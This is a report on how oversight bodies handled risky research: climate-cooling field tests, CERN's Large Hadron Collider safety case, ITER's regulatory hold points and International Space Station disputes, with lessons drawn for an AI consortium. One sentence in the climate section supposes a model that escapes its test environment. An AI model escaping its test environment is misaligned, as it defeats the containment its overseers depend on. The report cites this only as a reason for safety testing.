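Some people concluded that nobody can properly govern small, early experiments like this one. Shuchi Talati, who co-chaired the committee, disagrees. Her role gives her a reason to defend oversight, but the failure of one committee set up without Swedish members is weak evidence against oversight in general.

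### ARIA's rules

Talati later joined the committee overseeing Exploring Climate Cooling, a programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that funds outdoor experiments. ARIA's *Exploring Climate Cooling Programme oversight and governance* (2025) bars funding for activities that break domestic or international law or violate Indigenous rights. It also requires each team to show that its tests comply with applicable laws.

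The committee examines the plans for outdoor experiments and can advise against funding one unless the team changes it. ARIA makes the final decision, but the committee may comment on it publicly without the agency's approval. Its main leverage is the embarrassment a public objection could cause.

The first project to go through this process pumps seawater onto Arctic sea ice, where it freezes and thickens the ice. On 9 December 2025 the ARIA Oversight Committee recommended funding it, provided that ARIA confirmed the team had followed all relevant laws, including those on Indigenous rights, and that the team continued to engage with local communities. ARIA replied nine days later, in *Re-thickening Arctic Sea Ice (RASi) outdoor experiment series* (2025). Trials began in Nunavut, Canada, in January 2026 and are due to run for three winters, according to *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates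 (January'2026)* (2026).

In the first half of 2026 ARIA was funding five projects with planned outdoor experiments, none of which had yet conducted one in Britain. It had reported finished assessments only for the sea-ice project. The process had produced a conditional approval, but it had not yet been tested by a case in which the committee wanted to stop an experiment that ARIA wanted to fund.

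### Danger or legitimacy?

Nobody showed that any of the three halted tests was likely to do serious physical harm. The LOHAFEX reviewers expected local, temporary changes, the SPICE panel accepted that the test was safe, and the SCoPEx flight would have carried no particles. Physical risk mattered most for LOHAFEX, where the research ministry made its approval depend on an environmental review. Even there, the longest-running argument was about whether Germany was keeping a promise it had helped to negotiate.

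Critics worried mainly about what the tests might lead to. The German environment ministry cited a Spiegel interview in which the LOHAFEX project head said that objections to iron fertilisation would be "swept aside" once people felt helpless about climate change. The ministry also noted that some Indian media saw the experiment as the start of a market worth billions. A finding that 300 square kilometres of plankton would recover does not address that concern. The last three SPICE criteria at least required the researchers to consider it.

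A project stopped for safety can restart after a better measurement or a safer design, but one stopped because the people affected had no say needs their participation, which more data from the balloon cannot replace. The German ministry responded to a treaty dispute mainly with ecological and legal reviews, which gave it grounds to proceed but did not persuade the critics.

An AI consortium could face both problems at once, because a training run may be dangerous in itself and also produce a model that outsiders do not want anyone to use. The consortium would need both safety tests, which could reveal that a model can escape its test environment, and public consultation on whether to build the model, because neither can replace the other.

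## CERN: a laboratory that was asked to stop and went ahead

Opponents of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva in which CERN smashes protons together, feared that it might destroy the Earth, a far greater physical harm than anyone expected from the halted climate tests. CERN reviewed the risk, concluded that there was none and switched the machine on in September 2008. How it reached that decision matters for AI because several plans for public AI laboratories use the label "CERN for AI".

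### How the Council votes and how a member leaves

In 2008 CERN had 20 member states. Each had one vote in the Council, whatever it paid. The majority required depends on the subject, under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), which the members amended in 1971:

| Decision | Majority required | Votes needed if all 20 members vote |
|---|---|---|
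| Ordinary scientific and technical policy | More than half of members voting | 11 |
| A programme's share of the budget | Two-thirds of members voting | 14 |
| Approving a new programme, or changing a programme's definition | Two-thirds of all members | 14 |
| Appointing or dismissing the Director-General | Two-thirds of all members | 14 |
| Admitting a new member | Unanimity | 20 |

The convention has no rule for halting an experiment because it is dangerous, so worried members would have to use its other rules. If the Council treated a halt as ordinary policy, eleven votes would be enough. If it treated a halt as a change to the programme's definition, seven members could block it. Seven members who wanted a halt could also refuse to pass the budget, but the convention does not specify what would then happen to a working accelerator. The Director-General, as chief executive, could presumably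 order a shutdown without waiting for the Council, but would need the members' continued support.

A member leaves by giving written notice, which takes effect at the end of the following financial year, so a state that gave notice in January would remain a member for almost two years. Members have sometimes left faster. Yugoslavia gave notice on 29 September 1961, the first day the convention allowed, and asked to leave at the end of that year because it was struggling to pay (CERN's *Yugoslavia quits*). Spain left at the end of 1968, after CERN's finance committee had refused to reduce its contribution further (CERN's *Spain quits*). Under the convention, withdrawals dissolve CERN automatically only if fewer than five members remain, so in 2008 sixteen states would have had to leave.

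### Black holes and strangelets

A black hole is an object so dense that nothing can escape its gravity. Under Einstein's theory of gravity, the LHC's collisions are far too weak to make one. But some physicists have speculated that space has extra dimensions, too small to notice, that would make gravity much stronger at short range. If so, the collider might produce microscopic black holes. Critics feared that one could settle inside the Earth and slowly consume it.

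The other main fear concerned strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing many "strange" quarks, which are heavier than the quarks in ordinary atoms. A stable strangelet with a negative charge might attract ordinary nuclei and convert them into more strange matter.

In 2003 a panel that CERN described as independent concluded that neither posed a threat. It dismissed black holes because they should evaporate almost at once by giving off Hawking radiation, an effect Stephen Hawking had predicted in the 1970s but nobody had observed. A year later William Unruh, a physicist whose earlier work had supported Hawking's prediction, wrote in a co-authored paper that it was an open question whether real black holes emit this radiation. Unruh thought critics of the collider had missed the point, and that physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate. Still, his paper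 made it harder to rest the safety case on evaporation alone, according to *The Black Hole Case*, a law review article (Johnson, 2009).

### The cosmic-ray argument

CERN's management commissioned a new report in response to public questions. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, still expected black holes to evaporate, but also asked what would happen if they did not. Their main evidence came from cosmic rays, particles from space that strike the Earth all the time:

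1. A cosmic ray that hits a stationary proton matches the energy of an LHC collision if it carries about 10¹⁷ electronvolts, the unit physicists use for the energy of particles.
2. About 250,000 cosmic rays with at least that much energy hit the Earth every second. Over 4.5 billion years, that makes more than 3 × 10²² collisions.
3. Each of the LHC's two largest general-purpose detectors would record about 10¹⁷ collisions over its planned life. Nature has therefore already carried out the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on Earth.
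4. The Sun has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, so it has been through about a billion such programmes.
5. Both still exist, so collisions at this energy do not produce anything that destroys planets or stars.

The last step of the argument has a gap. A cosmic ray arrives at enormous speed and whatever it creates keeps moving, so a neutral black hole made this way could pass straight through the Earth. In the LHC, two beams meet head-on and their motion largely cancels out, so a black hole made there might stay.

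Steven Giddings of the University of California and Michelangelo Mangano of CERN tried to close this gap in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008). They studied white dwarfs and neutron stars, the compact remains of dead stars, which are dense enough to trap even a fast, neutral black hole. If dangerous black holes could form, cosmic rays would have produced them in these stars, and the black holes would have destroyed the stars long ago. Neutron stars were less conclusive because their magnetic fields can slow cosmic rays. According to Johnson, the argument rested on eight white dwarfs with a suitable mass, age and magnetic field.

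The case against strangelets relied partly on the Moon's survival. The Moon has no atmosphere to protect it, and heavy nuclei have bombarded it for billions of years. The case also relied on measurements from the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), an American machine that had been colliding heavy nuclei for several years. A strangelet would need cool, dense matter to form, and these collisions are extremely hot. Ellis and colleagues compared the chance of making one to the chance of producing an ice cube in a furnace. The LHC's collisions would be at least as hot as RHIC's and contain a lower density of the particles that make up strangelets, so they should be even less likely to produce one.

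### Who checked the argument

Five physicists wrote the 2008 report. Four worked in CERN's theory division and the fifth at a Russian research institute, although the report's first version listed the fifth at CERN too. Mangano was one of the five, so he helped assess a safety case that depended on his own paper.

The president of the Council then asked the Scientific Policy Committee, a group of 20 outside scientists who advise CERN, for an independent opinion. A panel of five committee members, including the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft, reviewed the report and the paper. The committee unanimously approved the panel's conclusion, according to the CERN Courier. Britain's Institute of Physics and the committee of the American Physical Society's particle physics division also endorsed the report.

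These reviewers did not work for the laboratory, but their profession had waited decades for the machine. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) says that John Ellis, who co-wrote the report, later called the safety reviews a "foregone conclusion" with no scientific motivation. Overwhelming evidence can make a conclusion foregone, but that is a poor attitude for someone whose job is to look for mistakes.

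Johnson noticed that the wording grew more confident at each stage. Giddings and Mangano had found "no risk of any significance whatsoever" from black holes. The 2008 report changed this to "no conceivable danger", and the CERN Scientific Policy Committee's review, *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*, excluded "any possibility" of danger. The committee did acknowledge that the white dwarf argument would need more work before anyone applied it to much more powerful colliders.

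Outsiders saw the paper and the report only after the committee approved them in June, less than three months before the machine was due to start. In August, the astrophysicist Rainer Plaga replied that some risk remained and suggested raising the collider's energy in small steps. His first argument used an alternative model of black holes, but two physicists who had developed that model later co-wrote a paper arguing against any danger. His second was that Giddings and Mangano had assumed too large a minimum size for the black holes, and that smaller ones might pass through a white dwarf. Giddings and Mangano answered the first argument within 19 days but had not addressed the second when Johnson wrote, over a year later.

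The collider did start at lower energy, though for a different reason. After an electrical fault tore part of it from the tunnel floor in September 2008, CERN planned the first long run at half the design energy.

### How far can anyone trust a safety argument?

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, raised a problem that better physics alone cannot solve. A report's estimate of a risk is correct only if the report's argument is sound. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. The full probability is then:

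P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

P(X|A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound, which is the figure a safety report gives. P(X|not A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed.

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it does.

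- **If the argument is sound:** one in a billion × 0.999, or almost exactly one in a billion.
- **If the argument is flawed:** 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.
- **Total:** just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

Almost all of the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake in the argument. Refining the report's estimate to one in a trillion would hardly change the total. To conclude that the total is lower, a reader would need a reason to think that the argument is less likely to be wrong, or that a mistake in it is less likely to matter.

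Allowing one chance in a thousand for error is not excessive. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals were scrutinised as closely as the leading ones. Physics may be more reliable, but RHIC had been running for five years before two researchers noticed a flaw in its safety case. The case used the Earth's survival as evidence that collisions are harmless, but people could only observe a planet that had survived, however high the risk. The researchers corrected for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion a year, so the case's conclusion held.

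The physicists reply that several arguments support the LHC's safety. Any black holes it made should evaporate. If they do not, they should keep an electric charge. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth, and they have done no harm there. If black holes neither evaporate nor keep a charge, the white dwarfs show that they are harmless. Ord and colleagues agree that these arguments are much stronger together than any one of them is alone.

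Its strength depends on whether the arguments could fail together. In the example, a second argument with an unrelated one-in-a-thousand chance of error would cut the risk from mistakes to one in a billion. If a tenth of the flaws in the first argument also undermined the second, that risk would be one in ten million, a hundred times higher. One connection between the black hole arguments is reassuring, because black holes would lose their charge by a process closely related to Hawking radiation. If Hawking was wrong, they would probably stay charged, and the second argument would apply. But a mistake that the same small group of authors made throughout could weaken several arguments at once.

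Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning would not forbid everything that nobody can prove safe, such as dropping a pencil. They say there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so. For the collider, however, physicists had published papers describing possible mechanisms for such a disaster.

The formula shows why CERN needed to decide in advance how much risk was acceptable. It does not show that the LHC was dangerous, because nobody knew how likely a catastrophe would be if the safety case failed. Ord and colleagues used an illustrative limit of 1,000 expected deaths, in a world of 6.5 billion people. If the safety case had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought nobody could justify such a figure without further work,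 which they wanted a group with expertise beyond physics to attempt. The 2008 reviews set no limit, so Plaga could argue that some risk remained but had no agreed standard for showing that it was too much.

### Why no court stopped it

Opponents sued in several places, and no court ordered a halt.

| Where | What the opponents wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland, 2008 | An order against CERN | Dismissed because CERN has immunity under its treaties |
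| European Court of Human Rights, 2008 | An emergency order before the start | Refused in a short email without reasons |
| Hawaii, 2008 to 2010 | A halt until the US government had studied the environmental effects | Dismissed, and dismissed again on appeal |
| Germany, 2008 to 2010 | An order making Germany use its CERN membership to limit the collider's energy | Rejected by the Constitutional Court for lack of substantiation |

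Immunity decided only the Swiss case, but it also helps to explain the others. In Germany the claimant sued the German government instead of the laboratory. Even if she had won, the other members could have outvoted Germany, which had just one of the Council's 20 votes.

The American government had no vote at CERN. In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), the Ninth Circuit found that the United States was only an observer, with no control over CERN. The plaintiffs had never properly served CERN with the lawsuit, so a ruling in their favour would not have affected the collider. The court also held that "speculative fear of future harm" gave the plaintiffs no right to sue. Physicists who filed a brief in the case argued that withdrawing the American money, about 10 per cent of the funds, would not halt the project either (Atlantic Legal Foundation, 2009).

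The lower court in Hawaii had dismissed the case on 26 September 2008, after CERN had switched on the collider. The judge suggested that the political process was a better place for such objections.

Germany's Constitutional Court did comment on the danger. It found that the claimant could not give a "coherent account" of how her fears would come about, and noted that scientists overwhelmingly saw no danger (*German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world*, 2010). In a later ruling, a German court relied directly on the 2003 and 2008 safety reports (Live Science, *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*). That court had no independent assessment to compare with them.

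Immunity is justified because without it a court in one member state could shut down a laboratory that belongs to twenty. But if outside courts cannot intervene, people who fear the work need another body that will hear them and can order a halt. At CERN, only the Council had clear authority over the whole project, and its members were paying for the machine.

### What the Council did decide

On 19 June 2008 the Council "took note" of the Scientific Policy Committee's conclusion and agreed to present it at an open session the next day. CERN's *Hundred and Forty-Seventh Session of Council* (2008) lists unanimous votes on pension investments and staff working hours but no vote on whether the collider was safe enough to start, and the project continued by default.

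The Council can end cooperation with a country when its members want to. On 8 March 2022, two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, it met in an extraordinary session to consider a resolution condemning the invasion. The resolution needed the support of two-thirds of all member states (CERN, 2022). The Council suspended Russia's observer status the same day. In December 2023 it decided to end cooperation with Russia and its ally Belarus when their agreements expired (CERN, 2023). The agreement with Belarus ended on 27 June 2024 and the one with Russia on 30 November. The Council made an exception for a nuclear physics laboratory (*With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine*, Physics Today, 2024).

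Russia had no vote on the decision because it was not a member. Its foreign ministry's spokeswoman called the decision "politically motivated" (World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow* (2024)). Changing who could take part in the research was easier for the Council than giving up the laboratory's main machine would have been, yet cooperation continued for more than two and a half years after the invasion.

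The agreements also gave the Council a deadline. They renewed automatically for another five years unless one side gave at least six months' notice, which for Belarus meant by late December 2023. CERN's convention set no such deadline for deciding whether the collider was safe.

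## ITER: a treaty organisation under a national safety regulator

In January 2022 France's nuclear safety regulator refused to let ITER start assembling the core of its fusion reactor. ITER belongs to China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States, and none of them had a vote on the refusal. Immunity had kept a Swiss court from ruling on CERN's collider. ITER also has immunity, but its members promised in their founding treaty to obey the host country's safety laws.

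ITER is a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped steel vessel surrounded by magnets. The magnets hold a plasma, an extremely hot gas, away from the walls while deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, fuse and release energy. ITER Organization's *Rapport d'information 2025 sur la sûreté nucléaire et radioprotection du site ITER* (2026) gives the aim as at least 500 megawatts of fusion power, ten times the power used to heat the plasma, for more than six minutes.

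ITER's fusion reaction cannot run away, because the slightest disturbance ends it, according to *Enjeux ITER* (Belpomo, 2026), a presentation by the manager of ITER's building programme. The hazards are more local. Tritium is radioactive, and the neutrons from fusion gradually make the machine radioactive too. The designers have to protect the people working nearby and keep tritium and radioactive dust inside the building if something breaks.

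### How the ITER Council votes

The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006) gives the members three ways of deciding, set out in Article 6:

| Decision | Rule |
|---|---|
| Appointing the Director-General, setting the total budget, changing the cost shares, admitting a member, proposing amendments, waiving immunity | Unanimity |
| The annual programme and budget, updates to the project plan, and other matters not reserved for unanimity | Consensus if possible, otherwise a weighted vote |
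| Issues related to Article 14, on safety and licensing | As above, but Euratom must also agree |

The European Union takes part through Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. Votes reflect what each member contributes, but the treaty leaves the exact weights and the required majority to the Council's rules of procedure. Europe pays 45.6 per cent of the construction cost and each of the other six members pays 9.1 per cent. If votes matched those shares and a simple majority were enough, Europe would need one ally to win. The other six could outvote Europe only if they all voted together, and they could not outvote it on safety.

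Like CERN's convention, the treaty has no article on halting dangerous work. A halt would most naturally fall under Article 14, so it would need a weighted majority and Euratom's consent. A member that wanted to continue could argue that Article 14 covers only compliance with French law, not the halting of lawful work. It might then argue that a halt falls under the Council's power to do whatever else is "necessary to fulfill the purpose" of the organisation. The treaty requires unanimity to use that power, so if the argument succeeded, one member could block the halt.

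The Council normally meets only twice a year. A member or the Director-General can request an extra session, but the Council decides whether to hold it. In an emergency the Director-General, whom the treaty makes responsible for safety, would probably have to act first.

### Host Party and Host State

The treaty calls Euratom the "Host Party" and France the "Host State". Euratom must provide the site and can veto Council decisions on safety. France has no vote of its own in the Council, but under Article 14 the ITER Organization must observe French law on nuclear safety, radiation protection, licensing, occupational health and the environment.

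Even a unanimous Council therefore cannot exempt ITER from French safety law unless every member ratifies an amendment to the treaty. Euratom can veto a Council decision to stop work, but that veto cannot make the French regulator let the work continue.

Article 12 adds that immunity does not reduce ITER's duty to comply with these laws. It does not specify what France could do if ITER broke them, and lifting the organisation's immunity requires a unanimous Council decision. In practice, France's leverage comes from the permissions that ITER still needs. A French decree of November 2012 authorised ITER to create the installation and made the organisation its nuclear operator, answerable to the regulator. If ITER ignored a refusal, it would still need the same regulator's permission to run the machine.

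The ITER Organization is also responsible for parts it did not make. The members contribute mostly in kind, each through a domestic agency that hires manufacturers and delivers finished components to France. The organisation must supervise this whole supply chain, although the agencies have their own staff and budgets and sign the manufacturing contracts.

### Why the regulator refused

In November 2013 the regulator, then called the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN), set hold points at key stages of construction. The third covered assembly of the tokamak inside the cryostat, the vacuum chamber that encloses the vessel and its magnets. ITER applied to pass it on 1 February 2021, which gave ASN a year to examine the file. A week before that year ran out, in a letter of 25 January, ASN (2022) refused and gave seven grounds:

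| What ASN found | Why it mattered |
|---|---|
| ITER expected more neutrons over the machine's life than the design limit allowed | Neutrons make materials radioactive |
| ITER's radiation maps did not properly count the gradual build-up of radioactivity | ITER could not show that it would keep workers' exposure within limits, including in neighbouring rooms |
| The design of the radiation shielding was unfinished | Shielding is heavy, and its weight affects the supports under the tokamak |
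| ITER was unsure how much radioactive material an accident could set loose | The answer could change the systems that contain dust and remove tritium, and add weight |
| The model of the building left out recent and coming changes in weight, and damage already found | The concrete slab had come away from some of its earthquake bearings |
| The model left out an extreme earthquake and some combinations of heat and pressure | ITER had not shown that the structure would withstand them |
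| The first two sections of the vessel were the wrong shape | The planned methods of welding them and inspecting the welds might not work |

Most of these problems involve the slab under the building, which is 120 metres long, 80 metres wide and more than 1.5 metres thick. Thicker shielding would protect workers better but would put more weight on a slab that was already built. When ASN allowed ITER to pour the part under the tokamak in 2014, it asked ITER to prove, before installing any equipment, that the load would not be excessive. In 2022 ITER was still changing the design, so nobody could state the final load.

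ASN told ITER to settle the design, review it thoroughly, preferably with outside help, and then submit a new file. If the review found a conflict between radiation protection and the strength of the building, ITER would have to explain how it would resolve the conflict and how the solution would affect running the machine. These conditions for restarting are demanding, but an engineer can tell whether ITER has met them. Because assembly could not begin without the regulator's approval, an incomplete file was enough to stop it.

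### What stopped and what continued

Very little work stopped at first. *The next step in ITER licensing* (Perrier, 2022) described the hold point as a bar on welding the first two vessel sections together, a step considered irreversible. Perrier, who headed ITER's safety department, wrote that the refusal had not yet affected the schedule. The first section was nearly ready to go into the assembly pit, and the second needed several more months of preparation. World Nuclear News' *ITER tokamak assembly put on hold by regulator* reported that ITER had promised all the missing answers by the end of April.

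In its letter, ASN had stated more broadly that assembly of the tokamak could not begin, and had advised ITER against any step with the misshapen sections that would be hard to reverse. ITER lowered the first section into the pit anyway in May 2022. ASN recorded the move in its report on that year without calling it a breach, so it seems to have tolerated ITER's narrower reading. The section was removed for repair in 2023. Lowering it had been reversible, as ITER had claimed, but removing it took a second major lifting operation.

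The same report criticised "a lack of safety culture" in the way ITER had handled some manufacturing faults, including the misshapen sections, and urged it to provide information promptly and in full. A hold point depends on such information because, although ASN's inspectors can visit the site and ask for documents, the operator and its suppliers usually know about a fault first.

### The faulty components

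In November 2022 ITER disclosed two sets of defects. One was in the shape of the vessel sections, which ASN had already raised. Welding each section together from four segments had slightly distorted its outer walls. The edges where the sections would join were out of tolerance, so the automatic welding tools might not have been able to reach the joint or work properly.

The other defect, cracked cooling pipes on the thermal shields, was not among ASN's seven grounds. The shields are silver-coated panels that help keep the magnets at minus 269 degrees Celsius. About 23 kilometres of cooling pipe runs across them, according to Nuclear News' *Stress corrosion cracking and welding nonconformities are behind ITER's fresh delays* (2022). Some of the pipes had cracked through stress corrosion, in which chemical attack and mechanical strain together split the metal.

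Unlike the regulator's refusal, these faults stopped work on the tokamak, in 2023. ITER repaired the distorted edges by adding metal and machining it to shape. By the end of 2025 it had repaired every section delivered since 2022 and had two more to treat. Repairs to the vessel's thermal shields lasted until July 2026 (ITER Organization, 2026).

### A licence in stages

In June 2024 ITER's management presented a new plan to the Council. The previous plan, approved in 2016, scheduled the first plasma for December 2025 and fusion with tritium for 2035. ITER now aims to begin research in 2034, reach full magnetic energy in 2036 and start using tritium in 2039, according to Nuclear News' *ITER begins operations at its magnet cold test facility*.

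The plan also changed how ITER would prove that the machine is safe. A complete safety case needs data on how the plasma and materials behave at full power, and only the machine itself can supply much of that. ITER therefore proposed to build the case in stages:

1. Run plasmas of ordinary hydrogen, in a phase that does not count as nuclear.
2. Run plasmas of deuterium, which begins the nuclear phase.
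3. Fuse deuterium and tritium at reduced power.
4. Stop at a further hold point and use what the earlier stages revealed to complete the safety case for full power.
5. Fuse deuterium and tritium at full power.

In its report on 2023, ASN did not oppose this method but warned of "a significant industrial risk". ITER could spend ten years and billions of euros on the early stages and then find that it cannot demonstrate the safety of the next stage. The members would have paid for a finished machine that may not run at full power, and the regulator would face strong pressure to approve it.

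The method suits ITER because physicists know in advance that a hydrogen plasma is far less hazardous than one with tritium, whereas an AI developer cannot be sure that the early part of a training run is harmless.

### Did the regulator cause the redesign?

The old timetable was failing before the defects became public. ITER had already abandoned its 2025 target for first plasma, and ASN was waiting for a schedule that accounted for the pandemic. Nuclear News also listed uncertainty caused by Russia's war in Ukraine. The defects then added years of repairs. Even if ASN had approved assembly in February 2022, ITER would have had to stop and lift out the first section, and by Perrier's account ITER would probably not have been ready to weld before the faults came to light. ASN itself attributed the 2023 stoppage to the defects, and it had no obvious reason to play down its own part.

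The regulator had more influence on the contents of the plan. In its letter, it demanded a settled design and consistent figures for radiation and weight, and ITER had to admit that it could not produce a complete safety case in one step. The staged approach directly addresses that problem. ITER also decided to line the vessel with tungsten instead of toxic beryllium. This removes most of the risk of exposing workers to beryllium, makes the waste easier to manage, and probably makes ITER easier to license, but ASN had not ordered the change or cited beryllium as a ground for refusal.

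Nobody can say how much of the four-year slip in the tritium date each of these causes accounts for, partly because they overlap. The misshapen sections, for example, were both a manufacturing defect and a reason for the refusal. But the evidence does not support blaming the regulator alone, because for most of the time since 2022 ITER could not have welded the vessel even with permission.

### Where the hold point stands

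ASN merged with its technical support institute in January 2025 to form the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire et de radioprotection (ASNR), which kept the hold point. In its report on 2025, ASNR confirmed that assembly of the vessel "may only begin after authorisation" and that ITER planned to apply for it in 2026. ITER was also due to apply that year for changes to the 2013 decision that created the hold points. ASNR complained that ITER was not paying enough attention to the combined effect of its many technical changes, much the same problem as in 2022.

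ITER reports better relations with the regulator, and Belpomo's presentation lists restored trust among the project's achievements since 2023. In April 2026 ASNR agreed to exempt the vessel from the French and European rules on pressure equipment, which derive from fission reactors. Nuclear News' *ITER vacuum vessel exempted from fission-based regulation* (2026) explained that the main load on ITER's vessel comes from magnetic forces, whereas a fission reactor's vessel mainly has to withstand water pressure. The vessel remains under ASNR's supervision, and the exemption did not lift the hold point. ITER Organization's *38th ITER Council Meeting* (2026), a press release from June, welcomed the savings in time and money and reported progress in the licensing talks, but did not announce permission to weld.

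Meanwhile ITER has continued to install reactor modules in the pit. It installed the seventh of nine, each a vessel section with its shield and two magnets, on 25 and 26 November 2026, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). The last two should follow by mid-2027. Welding with twelve robots will then take about 30 months, according to Hochwarth's *Der 1400-t-Hub war nur der Anfang* (2026). In 2025, before it had applied again for permission, ITER signed a $180 million contract with Westinghouse to assemble the vessel.

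The hold point may soon delay the project, which it did not do in 2022. If ITER applied at the end of 2026 and ASNR again took a year, the answer would arrive some months after the last module. A refusal would also be harder to act on than it was in 2023, when ITER could lift out the only section in the pit. The seventh module went in between two others, with less than five centimetres to spare on each side at the tightest points, and would be much harder to remove. ITER has respected the bar on welding, but each lift has made a second refusal more difficult to carry out.

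### Leaving ITER

A member that thought the project too dangerous, or just too expensive, could not leave quickly. Article 26 barred withdrawals for the first ten years, until October 2017. Since then any member except Euratom has been able to give notice, which takes effect at the end of the following financial year. A member that leaves must still pay its full share of the construction cost, so leaving during construction saves it almost nothing on that cost. It also owes its share of the dismantling cost, but only if it leaves after the machine begins operating.

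Collecting the debt could be difficult. Under Article 25 the members settle disputes by consultation and mediation, and go to arbitration only if the parties agree. No court or tribunal has automatic authority to make a former member pay, or deliver a magnet its factories have half finished.

The treaty also has no article on expelling a member. CERN could end its cooperation with Russia because Russia was only an observer there, but Russia is a full member of ITER and would have to ratify any amendment allowing expulsion. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reported that Russia still had a role in the project in September 2026 despite European sanctions.

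The strict exit terms came after an earlier departure. In the 1990s ITER was a design project shared by Europe, Japan, Russia and the United States, with no commitment to build anything. Late in the decade Congress stopped funding it and the United States left. The partners had already been struggling with the price, and the remaining three designed a smaller machine at about half the cost, with a planned fusion power of 500 megawatts instead of 1,500. They approved it in 2001. The United States returned in 2003 and signed the treaty in 2006.

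The American exit probably added to the pressure to shrink the project, but the project continued. Congress objected mainly to the cost. A member leaving over a hazard might have even less effect, because the others could continue without it and would no longer have to answer its objections in the Council.

### The date when one member can end it

The treaty lasts 35 years, until October 2042, with the last five years, or fewer if France agrees, set aside for shutting the facility down. On the present schedule, ITER will start using tritium in 2039, two years after the shutdown period is due to begin. The Council can extend the treaty by up to ten years, but it must decide unanimously by October 2036, six years before the treaty expires.

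Until then, ending the treaty early requires every member's agreement, so any one of them can keep the project formally in existence. In 2036 this reverses, and any one member can block an extension. Unless all seven vote to extend the treaty or agree to change it in some other way, they will have almost no time left to use the machine they built to fuse deuterium and tritium.

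## The International Space Station: partners who disagree about a hazard

ITER's members have to obey a French regulator because their reactor stands in France. The International Space Station orbits about 400 kilometres above the Earth and has no host state, so only the partners can restrain one another. Since 2019 air has leaked, on and off, from a tunnel at the Russian end. The Russian space agency, Roscosmos, has maintained that the crew can safely stay, while NASA has feared a catastrophic failure, and no outside body can settle the disagreement.

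The partners are the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and eleven European countries, which take part through the European Space Agency. Each partner supplied some of the hardware and remains responsible for it. Crews have lived aboard continuously since November 2000.

### Who decides what

The partner governments signed an agreement in January 1998, and NASA has a separate memorandum with each of the other partners on how to run the station. The one with Russia, NASA and the Russian Space Agency's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the National Aeronautics and Space Administration* (1998), divides authority like this:

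| Matter | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Routine operations | A panel of all five partners, by consensus |
| Operational disputes that the panel cannot settle | The Multilateral Coordination Board, by consensus, or its NASA chair if the board cannot agree in time |
| Disputes that are mainly political | Officials consult, then the heads of the agencies, then governments |
| Whether the Russian modules are safe | Roscosmos certifies them, and NASA certifies the station as a whole |
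| An emergency with no agreed procedure | The partners consult, and NASA decides if time runs out or they cannot agree |

NASA's power as chair is limited. A partner that disputes a board decision may decline to carry it out on its own hardware while consultations continue, and the memorandum sets no deadline for those consultations. If the board decided that Russia should close a Russian module, Russia could apparently keep it open in the meantime. The safety article also does not specify what happens if Roscosmos certifies a module that NASA considers unsafe.

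An early dispute showed how much depends on who owns the hardware. In 2001 Russia wanted to take a paying passenger, Dennis Tito, to the station. All the other partners had concerns, according to a decision paper by the Multilateral Coordination Board (2001). The board met on 24 April after months of discussion, and Tito flew four days later on a Russian rocket.

In an emergency, if the partners have no procedure for what has happened and cannot agree on one in time, NASA makes the decisions needed to protect the station and its crew. It must still carry out those decisions using steps the partners agreed in advance. NASA's control centre in Houston, where a flight director leads each shift, shares command of the station with a Russian centre in Moscow. On board, a single commander is responsible for the whole crew's safety and can enforce safety and rescue procedures on behalf of every partner.

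The partners had to improvise in December 2022, when something, probably a tiny meteoroid or a piece of debris, struck a docked Russian Soyuz spacecraft and its coolant leaked out. They had no rule for where the three people who had arrived in it should shelter, or how they should evacuate, if their own vehicle was damaged. The partners' joint management team decided to bring the Soyuz back empty and send up another. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of Risks to Sustaining ISS Operations through 2030* (2024) praised the coordination as consistent and effective, although one of the three, the American Frank Rubio, spent 371 days in space. The partners managed this less than a year after Russia invaded Ukraine, and it helped that nobody disputed the coolant loss.

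### Seven years of leaks

The leaking tunnel, known by its Russian abbreviation PrK, connects the Zvezda module to a port where Progress cargo spacecraft dock. Zvezda contains living quarters and engines, and has been in orbit since 2000. The leak rates below come from SpaceNews for the early years, from Space.com's *ISS leaks among 50 'areas of concern' for astronaut safety* for 2024 and from NASA for June 2026:

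| When | Air lost per day |
|---|---|
| Normal loss from the whole station | About 0.27 kg |
| Worst point in the early years, whole station | 1.35 kg |
| February 2024 | 2.4 pounds (1.1 kg) |
| April 2024, the peak | 3.7 pounds (1.7 kg) |
| September 2024, after repairs | About a third below the peak |
| First week of June 2026 | 2 pounds (0.9 kg) |

Even at its peak, the leak was small for a station with as much pressurised space as a Boeing 747, and supply ships can bring more air. NASA worried mainly about the cracks causing the leak, because a growing crack could break the tunnel open.

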